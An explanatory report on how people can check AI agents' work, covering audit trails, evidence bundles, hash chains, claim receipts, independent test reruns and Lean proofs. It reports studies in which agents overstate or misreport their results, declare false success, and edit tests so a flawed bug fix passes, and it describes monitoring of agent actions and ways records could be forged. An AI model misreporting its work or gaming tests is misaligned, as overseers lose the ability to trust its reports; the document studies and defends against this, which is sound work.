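# What people need to see before relying on an AI agent's work, and how agents' actions are recorded for audit

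## What a person has to know before relying on an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or an email service. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can change files, update a database, send a message or pay a bill, often while the person who set the task is busy with something else. That person then has to decide whether to rely on the result. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have been working out what evidence people need to make that decision, and what records there should be of an agent's work so that somebody can reconstruct it afterwards.

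Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct 40 wrong prices in the shop's catalogue and send the new price list to a reseller, which sells the shop's goods on its own site. Twenty minutes later the agent writes that it has corrected all 40 prices and sent the list. The owner didn't watch any of the work. If a price is still wrong, the reseller's customers will buy at that price, and the owner may not find out until the accounts don't add up.

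The *harness* is the software that runs the agent, passes its tool calls to the catalogue and usually writes its log. When the language model produces a request such as "set item 17 to 12.50", the harness carries it out or refuses it, and returns the catalogue's reply to the model. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, stress that a model acts only through the harness, so the people who build it also decide what evidence is kept.

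The agent's *transcript* is the stored sequence of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and returned results. A *log* is any stored list of events, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone can check it. The transcript is one log of the pricing job, and the catalogue database's own list of changes is another. An *audit trail* is a record that lets someone who was not present reconstruct what was done, by whom and under what authority, and test that account. A shop may keep ten thousand lines of log and still have no audit trail if no line identifies the person who allowed the agent to email the reseller, or if the log can't be checked against an independent record.

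### Why the owner cannot simply watch

With 40 prices, the owner could approve each change, but that would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. So they were still paying attention, but they stepped in when something looked wrong instead of approving every step.

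The median stretch of unattended work in that study was about 45 seconds. Inside Anthropic, an AI laboratory, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing them at one per second would take a person about 32 years without sleep, so software screens every action before it runs and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

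Shi and DiFranzo conclude that when people stop watching, checking shifts to permissions, records, tests and means of repair. The shop owner checks the work in the twenty-first minute, when the job is over, and can look only at what somebody arranged to keep.

### Why "done" is only a claim

The agent's closing message is the easiest thing to look at, and it may well be true. But the agent is describing its own work, and nothing in the way a language model generates text forces the description to match what the agent did.

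Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often agents' reports of their work disagree with the records. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and ended with 435 usable work reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support, and 57 contained three or more.

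That figure covers overstatements as well as plain falsehoods, and it comes only from programming work. It also counts reports rather than individual claims. A report held nearly six checkable claims on average, so a bad claim usually sits among sound ones, and the shop owner cannot tell from the message which one is bad.

One agent created four new files and reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but the folder held 10. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and wrote "Done." The tests had passed and the upload had gone through, but to a different branch (a separate line of versions) from the one the developer needed.

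*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, includes 679 cases (10.3%) in which the agent misrepresented its own actions. One user found that the agent had missed one of 15 files after reporting that it had updated them all.

Agents that fail tend to report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system contradicts the claim. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents fail, but it does mean that the absence of an error message is weak evidence that such an agent succeeded.

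When one agent hands parts of a job to others, the agent that reports the result may not have seen the evidence for it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If one subagent edits the prices and another sends the email, the owner may be reading a summary by a third agent that saw neither the edits nor the email.

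Yang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI model that compares each claim in a report with the earlier records in the transcript. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 59.71% when given only a one-line request to find any. The researchers supplied both the categories and the correct answers, so an independent test might find a lower rate. A detector of this kind can also use only the information in the records.

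### Four questions and the records that answer them

To know whether the new price list is right, the owner needs an *evidence bundle*, which is the material delivered with an agent's output so that people can check its claims. For the catalogue, the bundle would contain the old and new prices of each of the 40 items side by side, the supplier's sheet the agent took the new prices from, and the result of a test for changes to any other item. The owner can compare a few rows with the sheet in a minute or two, without repeating the job.

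The bundle also has to identify the version it concerns. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had run on the older version of the software before the new one started. A test of the 40 prices is also worth little if the agent then edited the file before sending it.

Before relying on an agent's work, a person has to know who checked it. A *review record* shows who examined an output, which version they examined, what they were shown, what they checked and what they decided. Suppose an employee looked at five of the agent's 40 changes at ten past two and clicked "approve". If the record contained only the word "approved", the owner could believe that somebody had read all 40. A useful record would list the five and show that any change made after ten past two has not been reviewed.

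*Can it be undone?* The owner would want a *known-good state*, meaning a saved state of a system that passed stated checks at a recorded time and can be restored. The obvious candidate is that morning's copy of the catalogue, but 40 of its prices are wrong. The copy may still serve if somebody confirmed that it opens, contains every product and loads in the shop's software, though it is known to be good only in those respects.

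Restoring the catalogue does not unsend the email. Anthropic's researchers used its model, Claude, to classify a sample of agent actions and estimated that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Their example was a message to a customer, and the list sent to the reseller belongs in the same group. If the prices are wrong, the owner has to send a correction and hope that the reseller acts on it in time. Shi and DiFranzo argue for this reason that a system should ask for human approval before a step that is consequential and hard to reverse, since asking afterward is too late. For the pricing job, one question before the email would be more useful than 40 during the editing.

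A person has to know whether the reseller received the list and applied it. The record for this is a *receipt*, which attests that a particular event took place. How much it proves depends on who issued it. The agent's report that it sent the list shows at most that its email tool accepted the request. A notice from the reseller's mail server would show that the email arrived. Only the reseller can confirm that its site now uses the 40 new prices.

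These events can easily occur without each other. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to return an item bought on Amazon. The researchers forged the reply to the return request so that the agent received the standard web code for success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, relied on that code and declared the job finished at its fifth step, without ever checking the status of the order.

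Public descriptions of agent systems cover the record of actions far better than they cover the other kinds of evidence. Shi and DiFranzo read 63 research papers, technical documents and policy texts and noted what each made clearly visible. They found traces of the agent's actions in 37, a checker independent of the agent in 4, and a means of recovery in 2. These counts do not establish how common such controls are, because the documents were chosen for their detail and a company may have controls that it does not describe. They do suggest that a buyer who compares products by their public documentation will learn much more about logging than about recovery.

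### Accepting right work and rejecting wrong work

Records help only if the person who has them makes the right decision. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It can fail in two directions:

| | The owner accepts the list | The owner rejects the list |
|---|---|---|
| **The list is right** | Appropriate reliance: the reseller gets correct prices | Under-reliance: the owner redoes 40 prices for nothing |
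| **The list is wrong** | Over-reliance: customers buy at wrong prices | Appropriate reliance: the owner has the errors fixed first |

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, pushes people towards the lower left cell. Part of the cause is the effort that checking takes. Shi and DiFranzo cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people could accept an AI's recommendation because checking it took more effort than relying on it. People are more likely to check forty rows of old and new prices than to look for the same forty changes in a three-hundred-page transcript.

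An owner needs to know more than how reliable the agent is in general. Suppose the agent gets 90 price lists out of 100 right. An owner who accepts every list makes 90 correct decisions. Another owner tries to be more careful by accepting 90 lists and rejecting 10, but she picks the 10 at random. On average, she accepts 81 of the good lists and rejects one of the bad ones, which makes 82 correct decisions. Her acceptance rate matches the agent's accuracy exactly, but she makes eight fewer correct decisions than the owner who accepts everything.

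To do better than accepting the agent's price list blindly, a person needs evidence about that particular list that would differ depending on whether the list was good or bad. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much each mistake would cost. Redoing 40 prices may take an hour, whereas a wrong list could wipe out a season's profit on those goods.

### What a tamper-evident log can and cannot show

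All this assumes that nobody has altered the records since they were written. Anyone who can write to a log file can usually also change its existing entries. Three cryptographic tools make such changes detectable.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit almost certainly changes it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If the owner keeps the hash of the price list she approved, and the reseller computes the same hash from the file that arrived, they have the same list.

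A *digital signature* ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer has two matching keys, one private and one public. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file's contents are true.

A *hash chain* applies the first tool to a sequence. The fingerprint of each log entry depends on that entry and on the fingerprint before it:

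fingerprint *n* = H(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

where H is the hash function. A toy version, simple enough for pencil and paper, shows what this achieves. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. Suppose that in the course of the pricing job the agent also deleted three products that it took for duplicates:

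| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed 40 prices | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Deleted 3 products | 7 × 40 + 3 = 283 | 83 |
| 3 | Sent 40 prices to the reseller | 7 × 83 + 40 = 621 | 21 |

Suppose someone with access to the log changes entry 2 to "deleted 0 products". Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 40 + 0 = 280, so the fingerprint should be 80, but the log has 83. The forger can replace 83 with 80, but then entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 80 + 40 = 600 gives 00 and the log has 21. If the forger replaces that too, the whole chain is consistent again, but an owner who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 21, can detect the forgery because the log now ends in 00.

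A signature on the last fingerprint gives the same protection against a forger, but only if the forger lacks the private key, and the harness that writes the log often holds that key. The toy rule is far too weak for real use, because "deleted 103 products" would also give 83. With a real hash function, nobody could find such a substitute.

In the next case, entry 2 is left out before the chain is built. The agent deletes the three products, but the harness, through a fault or by design, never records the deletion. The log then has only two entries. The first gives 40, as before, and the second, the email to the reseller, gives 7 × 40 + 40 = 320 and so 20. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 40 and 20, matching the log. The harness signs the 20 and the signature is valid, so every check passes even though the deletion is missing from the log.

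A log has *integrity* if its entries have not been altered since they were written, and *completeness* if it records every event of the relevant kind. The two-entry log has integrity but is not complete. Hashes and signatures protect integrity, but they cannot establish completeness because they are computed only from recorded entries. To check for missing events, the owner would have to compare the log with something that the harness did not write, such as the shop database's own product count, which fell from 1,200 in the morning to 1,197 that night.

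## A coding agent's change and the evidence delivered with it

The shop owner could check the agent's log against the database's count of products. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug has more to check against. Version-control software keeps every earlier version of a program's files. Many programs also come with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A coding agent can run these tests and deliver the output with its change.

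OpenAI launched a coding agent called Codex in May 2025. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company promised that Codex would provide "verifiable evidence of its actions through citations of terminal logs and test outputs".

### How Codex cites its work

Codex works on each task in a separate container, an isolated software environment that holds a copy of the project's repository (its files and their history). It reads and edits files and runs commands there, usually for 1 to 30 minutes. When it finishes, it makes a commit, a saved version of the project. The developer can then ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's main version.

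OpenAI also published the standing instructions Codex received before each task. If Codex had read files or used the terminal, it had to add citations to its final answer. A file citation gives the file's path and line numbers, and a terminal citation gives the identifier of a stored piece of output and the lines within it. Codex had to cite files for code changes and terminal output for test results, and make sure the cited lines were relevant to the text they supported. If the developers had listed checks in a file called AGENTS.md, Codex had to run all of them after its last change.

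A developer who reads "all tests pass" can follow the citation to the test output, so an invented result is easy to catch. But the agent chooses which command to run and which lines to cite, so a citation can lead to real output that doesn't support the claim. OpenAI told users they still had to review all of the agent's code by hand before running or merging it.

When the company moved Codex to a newer model, GPT-5-Codex, each task still came with logs, test results and citations, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils new model GPT-5-Codex optimized for agentic coding*. *AI Agent Review Packets Are the New Final Answer* (Crosley, 2026) describes further records that developers can now collect. Companies that use Codex can export its prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. Claude Code lets developers run their own software before and after each tool call,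 so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Crosley proposes putting all this into a "review packet" that sets each claim beside its proof, with screenshots and checks of the live site where they matter.

### What each item can expose

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 235 of them (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was under six minutes. Because the study included only challenged claims, these figures show the kinds of error and the effort needed to resolve them, but not how often agents make them. The cases are useful for testing which errors a bundle would have caught.

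The change usually comes as a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. A reviewer can use it to spot claims about code that isn't there. One agent listed a button among "7 locations updated", but it had only added a line to the button's file to make a new component available and never used the component. Another reported a list with "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. A diff can't show code that the agent should have changed but didn't. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result. The diff would have shown the new limit, but not the unchanged code that made the page still request 100 results each time.

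Developers need to see the full text of the agent's commands and their complete output. An agent in the same collection ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". It saw that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A developer who saw the full command would have noticed the filter. Complete output can still come from a test that doesn't cover the claim. One agent tested a plugin with a *mock*, a stand-in for the real service, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The plugin hung as soon as the user started it with the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

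Test results from before and after the change show whether a test detects the bug. A useful new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, found that for most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

The earlier run also helps when a test fails. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents a series of requests to build and extend a feature, and scored each stage with hidden tests. At 367 stages, the agent's own last test failed. In 321 of these cases, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but it had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23.

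A test run can't expose an error in code that no test reaches. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

A record of the environment and version shows what the agent tested. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. If the bundle had included hashes of the tested and delivered files, anyone could have seen the mismatch without reading the code. Matching hashes wouldn't show that the program also works on a customer's machine, which may have different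 software installed.

The sources consulted (documentation, error reports, files the agent read) matter most when the agent explains a cause. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection explained a missing message by saying that a tool called Fractor never prints it during a trial run. The developer then supplied output from a trial run that included the message. If the agent had been required to name a source for its claim, the developer could have seen whether it had one. A list of sources is weaker evidence that the agent read enough. Another agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but it had missed separate controls on the same page that still used the old text boxes.

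The last item is a list of what the agent left undone. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Such admissions therefore seem credible, though the numbers are small. An empty list is much less reliable, because an agent can only list the gaps it knows about. In *FeatureArc*, agents working on a stage that followed a failed one did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of cases.

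### A bug fix that passes every test

Suppose the shop takes 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, and a customer complains that she paid full price for a basket that came to exactly 100. The shop's software stores prices as binary fractions, which can't represent most amounts in cents exactly, so it added her basket up to 99.99999999999999 and didn't apply the discount. The right fix is to round the total to the nearest cent before comparing it with 100, but the agent rounds it to the nearest euro.

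The agent's change gives the customer's basket its discount, but it also discounts a basket of 99.60, which rounds to 100. The shop already has three tests, and one of them checks that a basket of 99.60 costs 99.60. The basket now costs 89.64, so the test fails. The agent edits the test to use a basket of 99.40 instead, which rounds down to 99 and gets no discount. It adds a fourth test for the customer's basket, runs all four and reports, "Fixed the discount bug. All 4 tests pass."

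| Test | Old code | New code, agent's tests | New code, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 120 costs 108 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order of 80 costs 80 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order of 99.60 costs 99.60 | Pass | Agent changed it to 99.40: pass | Fail: costs 89.64 |
| Basket of exactly 100 costs 90 | Fail | Pass | Not among the original tests |

All four tests pass, and the agent can cite genuine terminal output to show it. The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as it should, and the tested file is the one delivered. The diff includes the edited test, where one amount has changed from 99.60 to 99.40. A careful reader might ask why, but a busy reviewer could easily miss the edit in a change of several hundred lines.

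The item that exposes the error reliably is a run of the original tests on the new code, by a process that the agent doesn't control. Many projects already have a build server, a computer that tests each proposed change, and it could do this in four steps:

1. Fetch the last version from before the agent's work out of the shop's own repository, and not out of the agent's container.
2. Copy in the agent's changes to the program, but keep the original test files and test settings.
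3. Run the original tests in a fresh container, with a command that the developer wrote.
4. Store the result where the agent can't edit it.

The server uses a fresh container because the agent may have changed an installed library in its own, and it uses the original settings because one line in them can make the test software skip a test. It runs the three original tests, and one fails with "expected 99.60, got 89.64", so the developer knows that something is wrong and where to look. Without the rerun, the shop would have lost nearly 10 euros on every order between 99.50 and 99.99.

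A failure in this rerun doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. If the owner had asked for the discount to start at 90 euros, the old test would fail on correct code and need updating. A person still has to decide whether the code or the old test is right. The rerun can also catch only mistakes that the project's existing tests cover. If the shop had never tested an order just below 100 euros, all the original tests would have passed.

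Agents exploit tests when they have a strong reason to. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 did so in 54.0% of the tasks in one of the benchmark's sets. These tasks were impossible by design, and the models are now old.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined more ordinary work, covering 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps, mostly because the task called for new tests. The study checked for the pattern in the discount example, where the code passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the original ones, and found no cases. It confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved.

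*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 24–30% lower if an agent had helped with it, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23–49% lower. Because the sample includes only merged pull requests, it misses any weakened tests that reviewers caught and rejected. Still, coding agents don't appear to weaken tests routinely. The rerun is worth having because it takes little effort and the agent's own bundle can look perfect without it.

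### How far a passing test can be trusted

A more common problem is that an agent writes a test in good faith but tests the wrong thing. In *FeatureArc*, the agent's own last test passed at 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50.4% pass rate across all stages. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the result of its own last test gave a developer almost no information about whether the code was right. The hidden pass rate was 68.6% when that test had passed and 68.1% when it had failed.

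Wang and colleagues chose a hard setting, in which nobody told the agents when a stage had failed and the agents kept building on their own mistakes. After a failed stage, 75.5% of the agents' passing results were false, and 28.7% were still false after a stage that had passed. The 28.7% figure is closer to the situation of a developer who asks for one fix in a working program.

The researchers also looked at 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation the code failed to meet. In 12 more, that expectation followed from the specification, and in the other 14 it followed from the starting code. An agent that misreads a requirement when it writes the code can easily misread it the same way when it writes the test.

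Tests written by someone else remove that problem but leave others. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, with tests that the agent can't see. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what to merge) from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%.

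METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

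The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Code quality is a matter of upkeep and taste, but the other two mean that the program misbehaves even though it passed the hidden tests. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also notes that the maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use, and that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer agents may do better.

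Tests can also reject correct work. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the solution. One test called a function by the name `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
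- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI had picked these 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The company also found that the models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. An agent may therefore pass by remembering a fix, and such a pass is little evidence of how it will handle a new bug in the shop's discount code.

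For its result, METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems. They found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch, and correcting for that error rate barely changed the result.

Tests written by an independent author are much better evidence than tests the agent wrote itself, but they can still be wrong. A developer who treats them as final will merge some bad patches and reject some good ones.

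### The minimum action-evidence bundle

Test results show whether code works. They don't show whether the agent had permission to change it. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, compared 24 research papers and standards and derived from them a "minimum action-evidence bundle", a list of seven fields that should accompany any action with consequences outside the agent's own environment. In the discount example, that action is sending the commit to the shop's shared repository. Suppose that the shop lets agents do this, on a separate branch, whenever the tests pass:

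| Field | What it records | Entry for the discount fix |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity and authority scope | Who acted, for whom, and with what permissions | The agent's account, acting for the developer, with access to side branches only |
| Policy identifier and decision record | The rule that applied and the verdict | "Agents may send to side branches if tests pass": allow |
| Pre-action state reference | The state of the system when the decision was made | Hash of the last commit before the agent's work |
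| Proposed action and resolved parameters | Exactly what the agent was about to do | Send two changed files to the branch "discount-fix" |
| Mediation outcome and exception path | Whether the action went through as proposed, was altered or needed approval | Allowed as proposed, no human approval needed |
| External side-effect handle | The identifier of the result in the outside system | Number of the new commit |
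| Trace linkage and optional attestation | A pointer to the full record and, where needed, proof that a safety check ran | Link to the signed transcript |

Every entry is correct, but baskets of 99.60 still wrongly get a discount. None of the seven fields holds a test result. The second comes closest, because the rule depends on the tests, but it records only that the harness detected four passes and allowed the action. The weakened test satisfied the rule when it shouldn't have, and it also misled the developer.

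The bundle would also help people find other mistakes. If the agent had sent its commit to the wrong branch, as one did in the earlier example with 225 passing tests, the fourth field would name that branch. The first two fields would show who had let the agent change the discount code. Koch and Wellbrock give the example of a purchasing agent that relies on an out-of-date supplier record and orders from a supplier the company hasn't approved. The third field would help in that case by identifying the version of the supplier list the agent used.

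They present the bundle as a minimum that doesn't replace more detailed records for particular kinds of work, and they haven't tested it on a running system. They predict that organisations that keep the full bundle will settle disputes more cheaply than those that log only final outputs, but they leave that for later studies to check.

For code, the bundle already identifies most of what an independent rerun needs. The third field leads to the original tests and the version to restore if the fix has to be undone, and the sixth leads to the agent's new code. A build server could fetch both, run the original tests on the new code, and add an eighth field with the result, the versions tested and the name of the system that ran them. For the discount fix, that field would read "original tests, run by the build server: 2 passed, 1 failed".

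## Research answers and mathematical proofs that others can recheck

A developer can run tests on an agent's code, but a research answer rarely comes with anything to run. It usually comes with citations, and sometimes with a log of the agent's searches. A reader can check the cited page for the quoted sentence, or check the log to see what the agent read, but the quotation and the log can both be genuine without supporting the claim.

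Suppose the shop sells electric bicycles, and the owner asks an agent how long the maker's warranty covers the battery on two models. The agent researches each model in a separate run. For the second model, it answers, "The warranty covers the battery for 2 years", and cites the maker's terms. A fault in the storage software then attaches the first run's log to this answer. The citation passes a check because the quoted sentence appears in the terms, and the log passes because nobody has altered it. But the log records the research on the first model, so the owner can't use it to find out how the agent reached this answer.

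A citation checker tests whether the quotation matches the source, and a log checker tests whether the entries are intact and in order, but neither tests whether the citation and the log belong to the same claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a missing association. Someone could exploit it by attaching the log of a thorough run to a claim that the agent made up.

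### What a receipt ties together

Their solution is a receipt for each claim, which the software running the agent writes once the agent has answered. It has four main parts:

1. The claim, with its hash and its exact position in the recorded answer. A checker cuts out the text at that position and compares it with the claim in the receipt. If the receipt has "3 years" and the answer has "2 years", the check fails.
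2. The exact source span, meaning the stretch of text that is supposed to support the claim. The receipt gives the document, where the span starts and ends, its wording and its hash, so an altered quotation fails the check.
3. The version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it. If the maker changes its warranty in April, the owner can still see that the agent read the March terms.
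4. The ordered steps that produced the answer, such as searching, opening the terms and replying. The software computes one hash over the whole sequence, so adding, deleting or reordering a step changes the hash.

A further hash then combines the parts:

joint fingerprint = H(steps, claim, position of the claim, source spans, version and settings)

In the bicycle example, the two runs' steps have different hashes, so the joint fingerprint doesn't match and the checker rejects the receipt. As with a hash chain, though, the owner needs a separate copy of the original fingerprint to catch a forger who recomputes everything.

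Hu and colleagues tested the receipt with 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds. Each began with a valid receipt and swapped one thing, such as the claim or the steps, for something from another answer or run. The checker detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). Simpler records did much worse on the same kinds of substitution:

| What the checker had | Detected when the claim came from elsewhere | Detected when the record came from another run |
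|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 57.8% |
| Citation and log | 18.0% | 63.3% |
| Citation and log with a shared run number | 22.7% | 94.5% |
| Full receipt | 99.2% | 99.2% |

A shared run number would probably have revealed the shop's filing fault. It helps much less when someone replaces the claim, because one run can produce many sentences and the number doesn't show which one a citation belongs to.

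The researchers also removed the receipt's checks one at a time. When a check was missing, the detection rate for the attack it was meant to catch fell to between 1.6% and 6.3%, while the rates for the other attacks stayed the same. Since the same team designed the receipt and the attacks, these results show that the checks work as designed, but not how often claims fail to match records in ordinary use. Time and storage are unlikely to be obstacles, because checking a receipt took about half a millisecond and storing the receipts added 16.9% to the size of the records.

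### An intact receipt for a false claim

In another test, the researchers made ten altered copies of each of 16 valid receipts. Nine copies of each receipt had a structural change, such as a different quotation, document version or order of steps, and the checker rejected all 144 of them. The tenth kept the structure intact but paired the source with a misleading claim. A simple word-matching rule, meant to judge whether the source supported the claim, accepted all 16 of these.

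The rule accepts a claim if at least half of its different words also appear in the cited span. Suppose the maker's terms read, "The warranty covers the motor for 10 years and the battery for 2 years", and the agent claims, "The warranty covers the battery for 12 years". Six of the claim's seven different words appear in the source, so the rule accepts it, even though the battery is covered for only 2 years. The receipt is also intact, because the agent did write this sentence after opening these terms, and the quotation is exact. A program can confirm all of this by comparing characters and hashes, without interpreting either sentence.

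The stronger support check keeps the word matching and also requires every number, name, date and duration in the claim to appear in the source. It rejects the claim if the claim and the source contain opposite words from a fixed list of 23 pairs, such as "opened" and "closed". It would reject the battery claim because the number 12 does not appear in the terms.

The researchers tested both rules on 384 pairs of claims and sources. Two people independently judged whether each source supported its claim, and a third settled their disagreements. The published rates imply that 192 pairs were supported and 192 were not. The stronger check accepted 14 of the unsupported pairs (a false acceptance rate of 0.0729), and word matching accepted 62. When an intact receipt was enough for acceptance, 180 of the unsupported pairs passed.

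The stronger check also wrongly rejected 28 of the supported pairs. Its *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were supported, was 0.9213, and its *recall*, the share of supported claims that it accepted, was 0.8542. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8865

Word matching scored 0.8019. On kinds of wording that the researchers had kept out of its development, the check had an F1 of 0.8679 and accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims.

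The check still only compares words. If the agent had claimed that the warranty covers the battery for 10 years, the check would have accepted the claim, because every number and duration in it appears in the maker's terms. The owner would have to read the sentence in the terms to see that the 10 years apply to the motor.

A further experiment tested receipts and support checks separately. Agents with neither accepted 28.8% of unsupported claims. Adding only receipts left the rate at 28.8%, while adding only the support check reduced it to 9.1%. So a company that adds only receipts to its research agent will be able to trace the agent's claims, but should not expect more of them to be true.

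The receipt also depends on a *trusted recorder*. Hu and colleagues assume that the software running the agent and the logger that stores what the agent sees both record events accurately. The hashes protect the record only once the answer is complete. If the logger records that the agent opened the March terms when it didn't, the receipt can still pass every check. They suggest adding outside evidence, such as a signed log made when the agent reads the source.

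### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a program can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

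A Lean file states a theorem in exact terms and then gives its proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and *axioms*, which are statements that mathematicians take as true without proof. Anyone can download the file and run the check again. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they kept an honest log of the work, so the check doesn't need the trusted recorder that a citation receipt relies on.

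The kernel certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the sentence in the paper. For Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, confidence in a Lean-checked solution depends on whether somebody translated the problem into Lean correctly. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If an agent left out the word "prime" when translating this into Lean, the theorem would be that every even number *n* greater than 2 is the sum of two whole numbers, which takes one line to prove because 2 and *n* − 2 add up to *n*. Lean would accept the proof, and the paper could truthfully report that Lean had checked it. A reader who knows the conjecture would see the mistake in the formal statement without reading the proof.

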